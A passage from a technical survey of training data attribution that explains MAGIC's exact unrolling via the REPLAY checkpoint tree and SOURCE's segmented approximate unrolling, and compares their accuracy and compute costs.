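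A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. Engstrom and colleagues use metagradients to improve such choices, for example to select training data for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. In MAGIC the choice is the weight vector $w$, so the metagradient is the list of scores $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$. One replay, which is one backward pass through the whole run, produces all of them.

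### Forward and reverse mode

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the weights. It has a row for every parameter and a column for every training example, and column $i$ is the response $r_T$ of example $z_i$. The scores for a query are then

$$(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) = \nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top J.$$

Unrolling can compute this product forward (forward mode) or backward (reverse mode). Only forward mode builds the columns of $J$.

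| | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
| What it carries from step to step | one parameter-sized vector per training example | one parameter-sized vector per query |
| When it can start | at the first update | after the last update |
| Result of carrying one vector | the effect of one example, or one fixed group, on every query | the effect of every example on one query |
| Past states it needs | none | all of them, from last to first |

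In the two-step run from the TracIn example, forward mode tracks A's response (0, then 1, then 0.5) and B's response (0, 0, then 1.5) separately. It then multiplies both final values by the query gradient at $\theta = 2.5$, which is −0.5, giving scores of −0.25 for A and −0.75 for B. Reverse mode starts with the query gradient of −0.5. Going back through the second update gives B's score of −0.75 and shrinks the running gradient to −0.25, and going back through the first gives A's score of −0.25. Reverse mode therefore produces the same scores while tracking one number instead of two.

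The difference between forward and reverse mode is very large with thousands of examples. One MAGIC experiment fine-tunes GPT-2 small on 4,608 pieces of text with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, so each response takes 1.5 gigabytes. Forward mode would have to hold 6.9 terabytes and update 4,608 responses at every step, while reverse mode holds one vector of 1.5 gigabytes.

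Forward mode is more useful when there are few settings. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared the two directions for tuning settings such as the learning rate. They point out that forward mode suits adjustments made during training, because its derivatives are available at every step. Attribution has one setting for each training example and usually few queries, so reverse mode is the natural choice.

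### Why the past states are a problem

Reverse mode uses the training gradients and the Hessian at $\theta_t$ to go back through step $t$, so it needs the states in the reverse of the order training produces them. For plain SGD, there is no simple way to recover $\theta_t$ from $\theta_{t+1}$, because the update subtracted a gradient that depends on $\theta_t$.

Saving the state at every training step soon becomes impractical. A model with a billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and Adam's two running averages bring each state to 12 gigabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would fill 1.2 petabytes. One could instead save only the starting state and retrain from it whenever the backward pass needs a later one, but that would take about 5 billion training steps, equivalent to 50,000 complete runs.

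Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, found an early way out by running the training itself backwards. It works for SGD with momentum, where a velocity $p_t$ accumulates past gradients:

$$p_{t+1} = \gamma p_t - (1-\gamma)\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, p_{t+1}.$$

Subtracting $\eta\, p_{t+1}$ from $\theta_{t+1}$ gives $\theta_t$. One can then compute the gradient at $\theta_t$ and solve the first equation for $p_t$. In exact arithmetic, only the final state needs to be stored.

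Computers round, however, so each multiplication by $\gamma = 0.9$ loses about 0.15 bits of information per number, which dividing by 0.9 later cannot recover. The method stores those lost bits instead of the usual 32 per number, which reduces memory by a factor of about 200. For a billion parameters and 100,000 steps, this would still take 1.9 terabytes. The bigger drawback is that the procedure works with only one kind of optimizer. A smaller $\gamma$ loses more bits at each step, and plain SGD has no velocity to run backwards.

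### REPLAY: a tree of saved states

REPLAY has no such requirement for the optimizer. It saves a few states, recomputes the others as needed, and discards the recomputed ones after use.

Let $s_t$ be the complete state at step $t$, which for Adam means the parameters and both running averages. Let $h_t(s_t, w)$ be the update that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$ when the examples have weights $w$. The backward pass goes as follows.

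1. Start with $u_T$, the gradient of the query's value with respect to the final state.
2. For each step $t$ from $T-1$ down to 0, fetch $s_t$ and the minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$, and form the single number $h_t(s_t, w)^\top u_{t+1}$, treating $u_{t+1}$ as a constant.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to $w$ and add the result to the scores. Only the examples in $\mathcal{B}_t$ receive anything.
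4. Differentiate the same number with respect to $s_t$. The result is $u_t$, the running gradient for the next step back.

For plain SGD, these are exactly the two updates in Hara and colleagues' backward procedure. With Adam, the running gradient also has entries for the optimizer's two moving averages, so the scores include the part of an example's gradient that momentum carries into later steps.

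REPLAY uses the tree to fetch $s_t$. Suppose training takes nine steps, and the first run saves $s_0$, $s_3$ and $s_6$ along with the final state. The backward pass needs $s_8$ first, so REPLAY trains again from $s_6$ for two steps, which produces $s_7$ and $s_8$. It goes back through the last three updates, deletes those two states, and does the same from $s_3$ and then from $s_0$. In total it takes 15 forward steps and holds at most five states besides the final one.

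For a longer run, REPLAY divides the path into $k$ segments, each segment into $k$ shorter ones, and so on until each piece is a single step. This takes about $\log_k T$ levels. Rebuilding all the segments at one level takes no more forward steps than one training run, so REPLAY takes at most $T \log_k T$ forward steps, plus $T$ backward steps. It needs to keep only about $k$ states per level at any time. The recomputed states must match the original ones, so REPLAY has to repeat the same batch order and every other random choice.

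The user chooses $k$, and with it the balance between storage and recomputation. For the billion-parameter run of 100,000 steps, the options include these:

| Branches $k$ | Levels | States held | Storage | Forward work, in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 34 | 0.4 TB | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.6 TB | 5 |
| 47 | 3 | 141 | 1.7 TB | 3 |
| 317 | 2 | 634 | 7.6 TB | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,200 TB | 1 |

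A binary tree is a poor choice here, because going from 2 branches to 10 adds only 0.2 terabytes of storage and removes 12 training runs. Two levels are enough to reduce storage from petabytes to an amount that fits on a few disks.

### What one metagradient costs

Ilyas and Engstrom say that REPLAY takes $T + T \log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps, but they don't give the base of the logarithm. They also report that computing a metagradient takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training in practice. The two figures are hard to reconcile with the usual bases. Their CIFAR-10 run makes 12 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 1,000, or 600 steps. For that run, the formula gives 10.2 times as many steps as training with base 2, and 7.4 times as many with the natural logarithm.

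The base of the logarithm is $k$. Engstrom and colleagues give the total as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, which is about 3 when $k = 25$ and $T = 600$ steps. The formula counts a backward step as one ordinary step, but a backward step normally takes more compute because it differentiates a calculation that already contains a gradient. If it takes one to three times the compute of an ordinary step, a tree with two levels takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training, which matches the measured range.

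A single level would also have worked for this network. With 10 million parameters and momentum, one state takes 80 megabytes, so the whole path fits in 48 gigabytes. The logarithm is therefore a small number that the user sets, and the length of the run mainly affects storage. With two levels, the number of saved states grows with the square root of $T$.

For one query on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom put TRAK and EK-FAC at 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, because both do most of their computation before the first query. MAGIC needs another replay for each further query, so it becomes the slower method when there are many. But a query can be any single number computed from the model, so the average loss on a whole test set also takes only one replay.

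Answering one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is modest for a fine-tuning run of an hour, but for a model whose pretraining cost millions of dollars, answering one query would cost several times that amount.

### The smoothness that MAGIC requires

MAGIC simply inserts the metagradient into the first-order prediction. Its scores are the exact derivatives of the run, apart from rounding, but this does not guarantee that they accurately predict what happens when an example's weight falls from 1 to 0.

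A model with one parameter shows how badly this can go. The parameter starts at 0. In the first update, example A moves it by 0.02 and the other examples move it by −0.01, so it reaches 0.01. All later updates use a loss with two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, and a peak between them at 0, so the parameter moves to 1. Without A, it would have been at −0.01 after the first update and ended at −1. With A's weight reduced slightly, to 0.9 for example, it would still have been above 0 after the first update and ended at 1. After a long run, the exact derivative with respect to A's weight is therefore practically zero, and so is A's score, although removing A moves the final parameter by 2.

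Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict MAGIC to training procedures that are smooth in the weights, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the metagradient only a little. A rough check is to retrain with an example's weight raised by a small amount, then retrain with it raised by twice as much. If training is smooth, the second change in the output should be about twice the first. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that without smoothness no method that adds up individual scores can predict well, so the restriction applies to competing methods too.

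Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but there is often a similar one that is. The CIFAR-10 network in the MAGIC experiments replaces the usual maximum over neighbouring activations with a softened version, $\epsilon \log \sum_j e^{x_j/\epsilon}$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$. If two neighbours have the values 1.00 and 0.99, an ordinary maximum sends the whole gradient to the first, and a tiny change in the parameters can switch it to the second. The softened maximum splits the gradient about 52 to 48, and the split shifts gradually as the parameters change.

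Adam needs a different fix. It divides each entry of the update by the square root of $v$, a running average of the squared gradient, and the derivative of $1/\sqrt{v}$ becomes very large when $v$ is close to zero. At $v = 10^{-12}$, its magnitude is about $5 \times 10^{17}$. The small constant Adam usually adds to the denominator hardly helps because it is added after the square root is taken. Ilyas and Engstrom add another constant inside the root, $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2 and $10^{-6}$ for Gemma-2B. Adding $10^{-8}$ makes the derivative at $v = 10^{-12}$ a million times smaller.

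The repair also changes the training. For an entry whose gradients are typically around $10^{-6}$, the constant of $10^{-8}$ makes the update about 100 times smaller than under ordinary Adam. Adding the constant later would not help explain an existing model, because retraining with it would produce a different model. MAGIC is therefore best suited to models whose developers planned for attribution before training. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that finding a smooth variant can also take considerable work.

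### Starting from a partly trained model

A simpler workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting parameters as the starting point. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, this is enough to make the rest of the run smooth. One plausible reason is that splits like the one on the ridge mostly happen early, when the parameters are still far from any minimum.

However, the scores then leave out everything the data did in those first steps. If a run uses each example only once, examples from the opening stage get a score of zero whatever their effect. If it uses them repeatedly, only the later uses count. A few hundred steps may be a negligible part of a long pretraining run, but 300 steps would be half of the CIFAR-10 run. In the earlier worked example with two directions of curvature, the first half of training supplied 49% of an example's response in the flat direction,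 all of which the scores would omit.

Retraining cannot reveal the omission if the retrained models also start from the partly trained parameters. The last-epoch test by Hara and colleagues had the same weakness. Fine-tuning avoids this problem in a sense, because it starts from a trained model anyway and people usually ask only about the fine-tuning data.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

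Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings:

- They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and predicted its loss on 50 test images.
- They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, passing four times through 4,608 pieces of 512 tokens each, and predicted the loss on 50 held-out pieces.
- They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instructions with answers and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to its layers.

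The MAGIC paper computed the LDS in each setting with the random choices fixed. With 1% of the data dropped, MAGIC reached 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B it reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. Its predictions for GPT-2 were also nearly perfect for small removals. MAGIC's predicted losses were close to the actual ones without rescaling, so its scores are useful for judging the size of an effect as well as for ranking.

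The Gemma-2B result shows that the method works through a network of 2 billion parameters, but LoRA makes the test less demanding. The optimizer updates only the added matrices, so each saved state is a small fraction of the size that full training would require.

Two later papers measured the accuracy again. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), including Ilyas, ran one replay per query and retrained 300 models for each removal size. They used ten seeds for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and four for a 92-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In *MathaMAGICal*, a separate group, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), trained language models of up to 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. They applied MAGIC to 100-step stretches at four stages of learning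 because scores for a full run overflowed.

| Experiment | Data dropped | LDS of MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 1% | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 5% | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2B with LoRA, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.97 |
| Language model on TinyStories, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 1% | 0.995 |
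| Language model on TinyStories, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 5% | 0.996 |
| Language model learning arithmetic, 100 steps, Lee and colleagues | 1% | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Lee and colleagues report the only results from outside the group that developed the method. They got 0.99 or more at three of their four stages. The lowest value came from the stage when the model was just starting to solve the arithmetic problems.

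Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the training data and found that MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more. They attribute the decline to curvature in the space of data weights. The first-order prediction is a tangent at the full dataset, and the true function bends away from it. For this reason, they consider MAGIC close to optimal among linear predictors. That seems fair for small removals, where a better method could hardly improve accuracy, but for large ones a line fitted to the outcomes of actual removals might predict better than the tangent.

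The decline on CIFAR-10 between 1% and 5% does not appear on TinyStories. The image network starts from random parameters, while the language model starts from pretrained ones and is fine-tuned on only 2,048 new pieces of text. The language model's outputs probably depend almost linearly on the data weights throughout this range, which makes fine-tuning the easier test.

These figures are also much higher than those Hara and colleagues got for small neural networks with the same derivative. Smoother training may account for some of the difference. The tests also differ. Hara and colleagues removed one example at a time, so errors could not cancel as they do in a sum over 500 images (1% of CIFAR-10).

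Removing a random subset is also milder than many removals that people care about, because it takes a little from every kind of data and leaves the mixture unchanged. Lee and colleagues deleted whole kinds of text and trained their 152-million-parameter model for eight more epochs. When they removed all the worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. In the 100-step scores, worked examples had been common among both the most helpful and the most harmful texts, and their average score was close to zero. Adding up those scores would have given little indication of the drop, though the deletion also covered a much longer stretch of training than the scores did.

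### Is the comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC fair?

The MAGIC experiments arguably test rival methods on a task they were not designed for. TRAK is designed to estimate the data's average effect over fresh training runs, while the experiments test predictions for one particular run. This puts TRAK at a disadvantage if the data's effects differ a lot from run to run.

They can differ a great deal. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and the correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues show that the correlation between two sets of linear predictions, taken over random subsets, equals the correlation between the underlying scores. If any two runs correlate at 0.09, the average over many runs correlates with each of them at $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a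 perfect estimate of that average would therefore have reached an LDS of only about 0.3 when tested against a single model. If runs on CIFAR-10 differed as much, the best rival's LDS of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for any method of its kind.

There is some evidence that they don't, or at least that the objection explains only part of the gap. In the ASTRA experiments, which did target the average run, EK-FAC reached only 0.25 with a ResNet-9, far below the result with a better inverse Hessian. The near-zero scores on Gemma-2B are harder to judge because all the runs start from the same pretrained parameters, which normally makes them more alike, but the effect of dropping 1% of the data is small and hard to detect.

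Ilyas and Engstrom reply that averaging accurate single-model predictions over seeds would also predict the average run. This is logically correct, but it leaves out the compute required. With a correlation of 0.09 between runs, it would take the averaged scores of about 43 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the true average. At 3 to 5 trainings per replay, a single query would require the compute of 130 to 215 trainings. Far fewer runs would be needed where the correlation between them is higher.

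The reply also does not show which method best predicts the average run for a given amount of computation, because the experiments tested only the single-model target. This hardly matters for explaining one particular model, a task at which TRAK and EK-FAC did poorly whatever the reason. It matters more for choosing the data for the next training run, because MAGIC's 0.96 measures how well it predicts one specific run, which nobody is going to repeat.

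## Approximate unrolling from a few checkpoints: SOURCE

MAGIC retraces every training step and needs a new replay for each query. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) uses only a few checkpoints and fills the gaps between them with averages. It estimates an example's average effect over random batch orders, rather than its effect in one particular run. SOURCE stands for "segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation", where "stationary" means the statistics of training stay constant within each segment.

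### From a long matrix product to two functions of curvature

In the unrolled formula, each use of an example changes the parameters slightly, and every later update multiplies that change by $I - \eta_t H_t$. In a run of 100,000 steps, the change from the first step is multiplied by 99,999 such matrices, all different. Bae and colleagues simplify the product in four steps.

1. They cut the run into $L$ segments, where segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ updates. A push made in segment $\ell$ passes through the rest of that segment and then through each later segment as a whole. Let $S_m$ be the product of all the matrices in segment $m$, and $c_\ell$ the sum of the pushes from segment $\ell$ as they stand at its end. The response is then $r_T = -\sum_\ell S_L \cdots S_{\ell+1}\, c_\ell$, which is still exact.
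2. They average over batch orders and treat the segments as independent, so that the average of the product becomes the product of the averages.
3. Within a segment, they replace the Hessian, the example's gradient and the learning rate by their averages $\bar H_\ell$, $\bar g_\ell$ and $\bar\eta_\ell$, and treat different steps as independent. All the matrices in the product are now the same, so $S_\ell$ becomes $(I - \bar\eta_\ell \bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell}$.
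4. They replace this power by a matrix exponential, since $1 - x$ is close to $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is small.

A minibatch of $B$ examples contains a given example $B/n$ times on average, so the batch size cancels, and the pushes within a segment form a geometric series. The result is

$$\bar S_\ell = \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell), \qquad \bar c_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\big(I - \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell)\big)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell,$$

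and the score is

$$\tau_i \approx -\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar S_L \cdots \bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar c_\ell.$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each matrix reduces to a single number:

$$\text{survival: } e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}, \qquad \text{contribution: } \frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

The first is the fraction of an earlier shift that remains at the end of the segment. It is close to 0 in steep directions and close to 1 in flat ones. The second is the total effect of the example's pushes during the segment. It approaches $1/\sigma$, the factor in the influence function, in steep directions and $\bar\eta K$, the factor in TracIn, in flat ones.

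### One segment gives the damped influence function

If the whole run is one segment, there are no later segments and only the contribution remains. Bae and colleagues point out that the function $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ has much the same shape if $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$, which gives

$$\tau_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top \Big(\bar H + \frac{1}{\bar\eta K} I\Big)^{-1} \bar g.$$

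This is the damped influence function, except that the Hessian and the gradient are averaged over training instead of taken at the end. The derivation also gives the damping constant, which would otherwise need tuning. The damping is strong for a short run, weakens as the run gets longer, and vanishes in the limit of infinite training.

The worked example, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, shows how close the approximations are. Each cell gives the value for the steep direction first.

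| Steps | Exact unrolling | SOURCE, one segment | Damped formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 / 9.52 | 1.00 / 9.52 | 0.91 / 9.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 63.2 | 1.00 / 63.2 | 0.99 / 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 / 100 | 1.00 / 100 | 1.00 / 90.9 |

The damped formula is always lower than SOURCE's contribution function, by at most 23%, and the gap is widest at a curvature of about $1.8/(\bar\eta K)$. This is accurate enough to give the correct sign for both queries in the 100-step example, where the undamped influence function was wrong for the first and TracIn was wrong for the second. The damped formula gives $0.45/n$ and $-0.91/n$, compared with true removal effects of $0.52/n$ and $-0.90/n$.

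*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* explains why LiSSA, the iterative solver for influence functions, follows the same rule when it stops early. The pushes within a segment add up to the truncated series that LiSSA computes, with training updates in place of solver steps.

### Why several segments help

With a single segment, SOURCE assumes that an example's gradient stays the same throughout training. Suppose instead that the model in the 100-step example learns a training example halfway through, so that the example's gradient is 1 for the first 50 steps and 0 afterwards. In the steep direction, the later updates erase almost all of the example's effect, and the exact factor is 0.005. SOURCE with one segment uses the average gradient of 0.5 for the whole run and gets 0.50, which is 100 times too large. With two segments it gets 0.007. In the flat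 direction, where little of the effect fades, one segment is enough, giving 4.76 when the exact value is 4.64.

Segments can also represent separate training stages. For an example that appears only in the first of two stages, the score is $-\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top \bar S_2\,\bar c_1$, with the size of the first dataset in place of $n$. In the earlier two-stage example, with 100 steps followed by 50 with the curvatures swapped, the exact factors were 0.95 and 0.05, and SOURCE gives 0.95 and 0.06. The second factor is slightly too large because each second-stage step keeps 90% of a shift in the steep direction, while SOURCE's exponential keeps 90.5%, and the difference compounds over 50 steps.

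### The algorithm and its cost

In practice, SOURCE works as follows.

1. Save $C$ checkpoints during training, along with the learning rates and step counts, and group the checkpoints into segments. For most tasks, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three equal segments.
2. At each checkpoint, go through the training data once to estimate the two EK-FAC factors of every layer. Average the factors over each segment and compute the eigenvectors of the averages.
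3. Using these shared eigenvectors, estimate the corrected eigenvalues at each checkpoint and average those too.
4. For each query, start with the gradient at the final parameters. For each segment, multiply it by the survival functions of all later segments and the contribution function of the segment itself, which gives one vector per segment.
5. Take the dot product of each vector with a training example's average gradient over that segment's checkpoints, and add up the results.

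EK-FAC suits this procedure because it approximates the Hessian by its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so computing the exponential of an enormous matrix only requires taking the exponential of each eigenvalue.

With momentum of 0.9, a gradient moves the parameters about ten times as far in total as it would without momentum, so SOURCE multiplies the learning rate by ten. For example, one of the image classifiers below trained on 6,144 pictures for 20 epochs, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.03. This gives 640 updates per segment and an effective learning rate of 0.3, so the matching damping constant is $1/(0.3 \times 640) = 0.0052$.

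Adam also rescales each entry of the gradient. If $\bar P$ is the diagonal matrix of these scales, the damping term becomes $\lambda \bar P^{-1}$, so parameters that Adam moves in large steps get less damping. But the eigenvectors from EK-FAC no longer make the exponential easy to compute, so Bae and colleagues use only the diagonal of the Hessian for it and keep EK-FAC for the inverse. This makes SOURCE a rougher approximation for Adam than for SGD.

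SOURCE takes about $C$ times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions (six times with six checkpoints), because it needs the factors and the training gradients at every checkpoint. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and does all its calculations at the average, which reduces the multiple to $L$, or three here. If only one training stage is of interest, SOURCE needs the training gradients only at that stage's checkpoints.

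Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on 4,656 Wikipedia sequences for three epochs in batches of eight takes 1,746 updates. Exact unrolling has to go back through all of them, while SOURCE needs six checkpoints. SOURCE still needs more from the training run than influence functions do, and Bae and colleagues recommend final-parameter methods when the details of training are not available.

### Results for fully trained models

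Bae and colleagues ran experiments on regression, image classification, text classification with BERT, and language modelling with GPT-2 small. They measured the LDS on random halves of the training data, with the average over seeds as the target. They computed each method's scores both from a single training run and as an average over ten models.

The most detailed results are for a multilayer perceptron trained on a 6,144-image subset of Fashion-MNIST. Representation similarity, the simplest method in the comparison, is the cosine similarity between two examples' activations in the last hidden layer.

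| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HyDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracIn and HyDRA follow the training path but ignore the curvature of the loss. Both did worse than influence functions, which use the curvature but ignore the path, so for a fully trained model the curvature mattered more than the path. Averaging over ten models hardly helped either method, probably because leaving out the curvature causes much the same error in every run.

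SOURCE combines the two kinds of information, and with a single training run it matched the score of influence functions averaged over ten models. Averaging over ten models takes ten rounds of EK-FAC computation and nine extra training runs, while SOURCE takes the equivalent of six rounds and no extra training.

Bae and colleagues also tried a brute-force approach. They trained 512 models on random halves of the data and, for each example, compared the average output of the models trained on it with that of the models trained without it. The resulting scores had an LDS of only 0.11, because 512 runs leave too much noise in each estimate when there are over 6,000 examples to separate.

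On the other fully trained models, SOURCE had the highest LDS when each method used a single run. With ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, which used a ResNet-9 classifier. EK-FAC's extra assumptions for convolutional layers likely explain the exception, since SOURCE relies on those assumptions as much as influence functions do.

The methods ranked mostly the same when the retrained models were trained on a larger or smaller share of the data. The exception was removing a single example, which sharply lowered every method's score. Results from linear models suggest that noise in the retraining caused the drop. When Bae and colleagues removed this noise by solving linear and logistic regression exactly, influence functions kept a high LDS even for single removals.

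Bae and colleagues weakened their comparison with influence functions by setting the damping for those functions to $10^{-8}$, practically zero, to match TRAK, which has none. Their own derivation implies a much larger value, which for the Fashion-MNIST classifier would be 0.0017 over the whole run, 170,000 times as much. Some of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from better damping, which influence functions could also use without extra computation. Comparing SOURCE with three segments to SOURCE with one is a fairer test of what segments add, and three typically had a higher LDS.

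### Models that stopped training early

Two further tasks used models far from convergence. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the target values in Fashion-MNIST and in a regression dataset on concrete strength, and trained for only three epochs to avoid overfitting. TracIn and SOURCE used a checkpoint from the end of each epoch.

TracIn beat influence functions on both of these tasks, although influence functions had done better on the fully trained versions of the same datasets. SOURCE beat both methods. These results match the worked example's prediction for a short run, where the influence function's factor is far too large in the flat direction.

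The low damping makes this error as large as possible. The noisy Fashion-MNIST run had 288 updates at an effective learning rate of 0.1. At that rate, a damping constant of $10^{-8}$ would suit a run of a billion updates, while a run of 288 updates needs about 0.035. TracIn therefore won partly because the other method's damping constant was badly chosen.

In the later ASTRA experiments, which included the noisy Fashion-MNIST task, influence functions did use the damping implied by SOURCE. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that influence functions with this damping and a more accurate inverse generally scored higher than TracIn and TRAK.

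Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression and a logistic regression for three epochs and applied SOURCE with one segment. SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions and TracIn for every share of the data they tested. Its lead over influence functions was largest after a few epochs and shrank as training continued. These models don't have several minima, so unfinished training is the most plausible explanation for the gap.

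### Attribution across training stages

The two-stage tests measured how the first dataset affected queries from the second. One model was trained to recognize handwritten digits, first for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The other, a pretrained ResNet-50, was fine-tuned for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 on art paintings.

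Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues applied them to both datasets combined. SOURCE used one segment per stage and calculated scores only for the first stage. It outperformed the other methods on both tasks. In these tests and the early-stopping ones, SOURCE with a single run typically beat the other methods even when those averaged over ten models.

Bae and colleagues do not discuss how TracIn and influence functions compared in the two-stage tests, so TracIn clearly beat influence functions only on the two models whose training stopped early. The second stages were also short and used the same general kind of data as the first. The data changes much more when a language model's training moves from web text to dialogue, and these results don't show how well SOURCE would work in that case.

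### Removing the top-ranked examples

Bae and colleagues also counted how many top-ranked training examples they had to remove to flip a correct prediction. For each of 100 test examples, they tried up to six removal sizes and retrained with three seeds per size, for a total of up to 1,800 training runs per method. As a baseline, they removed random training examples from the same class as the test example.

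Removing the training examples that SOURCE picked flipped more predictions than removing the same number picked by the other methods. SOURCE's lead was again larger where training had stopped early or had two stages. It also came first on CIFAR-10, where it had lost the ten-model LDS comparison, so the method that is best at finding the most helpful images is not always best at ranking random halves of the data.

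In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference version of the work, Bae, Lin and colleagues limited the computation needed for retraining by choosing only tasks that train in less than 20 minutes. Retraining for one task and one subset size still took up to 210 hours of computation.

### How safe are the assumptions?

SOURCE assumes that the Hessians at different steps are independent. Random minibatches vary independently, but the parameters change little from one step to the next, so the Hessians at nearby steps are similar. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect this correlation.

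Averaging the curvature does little harm if the curvature in some direction fluctuates from step to step, because the fluctuations largely cancel over a long segment. Lasting differences between runs cause larger errors. Suppose $\bar\eta K = 2$, and the curvature is 0.5 throughout the segment in half of all runs and 1.5 in the other half. The survival fractions are 0.37 and 0.05, which average 0.21. SOURCE averages the curvatures first and gets $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so it underestimates how much of an earlier effect survives.

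Bae and colleagues note that the gradients and Hessians of large transformers may change drastically during pretraining, so the assumption of constant statistics is probably weakest there. Using more segments would help but require more computation, and the fixed division into early, middle and late segments does not put the boundaries where the changes happen. Bae and colleagues leave automatic selection of the boundaries to future work.

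SOURCE averages over batch orders, so it doesn't need to know which batch contained an example. This is an advantage when predicting the average run, but it can be a serious drawback when explaining one particular model. Suppose the 100 steps of the worked example are a single pass through the data. In the steep direction, an example in the last batch keeps its whole effect on the final parameters, while one in the first batch loses nearly all of it. If the two examples have the same gradient, SOURCE with one segment gives them the same score. That score is a tenth of the correct value for the example in the last batch and far too high for the one in the first. Several passes through the data make the difference smaller, because each example then appears at several points in the run.

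Another limitation is that the Gauss-Newton matrix, which EK-FAC approximates, has no negative eigenvalues. This keeps the exponentials from growing without bound, but it also means the survival fraction can never exceed 1. Where the loss curves downwards, an early push grows during later training, but SOURCE can at most leave it unchanged.

### Later work with SOURCE

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* replaced the contribution function of each SOURCE segment with the damped inverse and computed it with ASTRA, the solver that combines EK-FAC with iterative corrections. This took 200 to 300 solver steps for each of the three segments. The change improved the LDS in almost all settings, with an especially large gain for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The damped inverse approximates the contribution function with an error of up to 23%, so the benefit of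 a more accurate Hessian evidently outweighed that error.

The same study found no evidence that a more accurate survival function helped. This result is consistent with testing on models trained in a single stage, where each later segment contains the same data and much of the final effect comes from the last segment. The result is weaker evidence about two-stage training, because a first-stage example can affect the final model only through the survival term.

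The study also tested averaging the parameters within each segment and, in the few settings it checked, found no meaningful difference from using separate checkpoints. Bae and colleagues had found a modest drop, from 0.46 to 0.42 on Fashion-MNIST. Averaging therefore seems to keep most of the accuracy with half the computation.

*Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, offers both SOURCE and MAGIC, so users can choose between approximate and exact unrolling. The two methods' published scores are a poor guide to that choice because MAGIC's test was much easier. MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed seed and only 1% of the data removed, while SOURCE scored 0.46 on Fashion-MNIST.

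## The cost of many queries and ways to share it

The choice between SOURCE and MAGIC depends on the number of queries as well as on accuracy. SOURCE does nearly all its computation before the first query, and each additional query adds little. MAGIC goes back through the whole training run for every query, so it can be the fastest method for one query but among the slowest for a thousand.

### The total cost of each method

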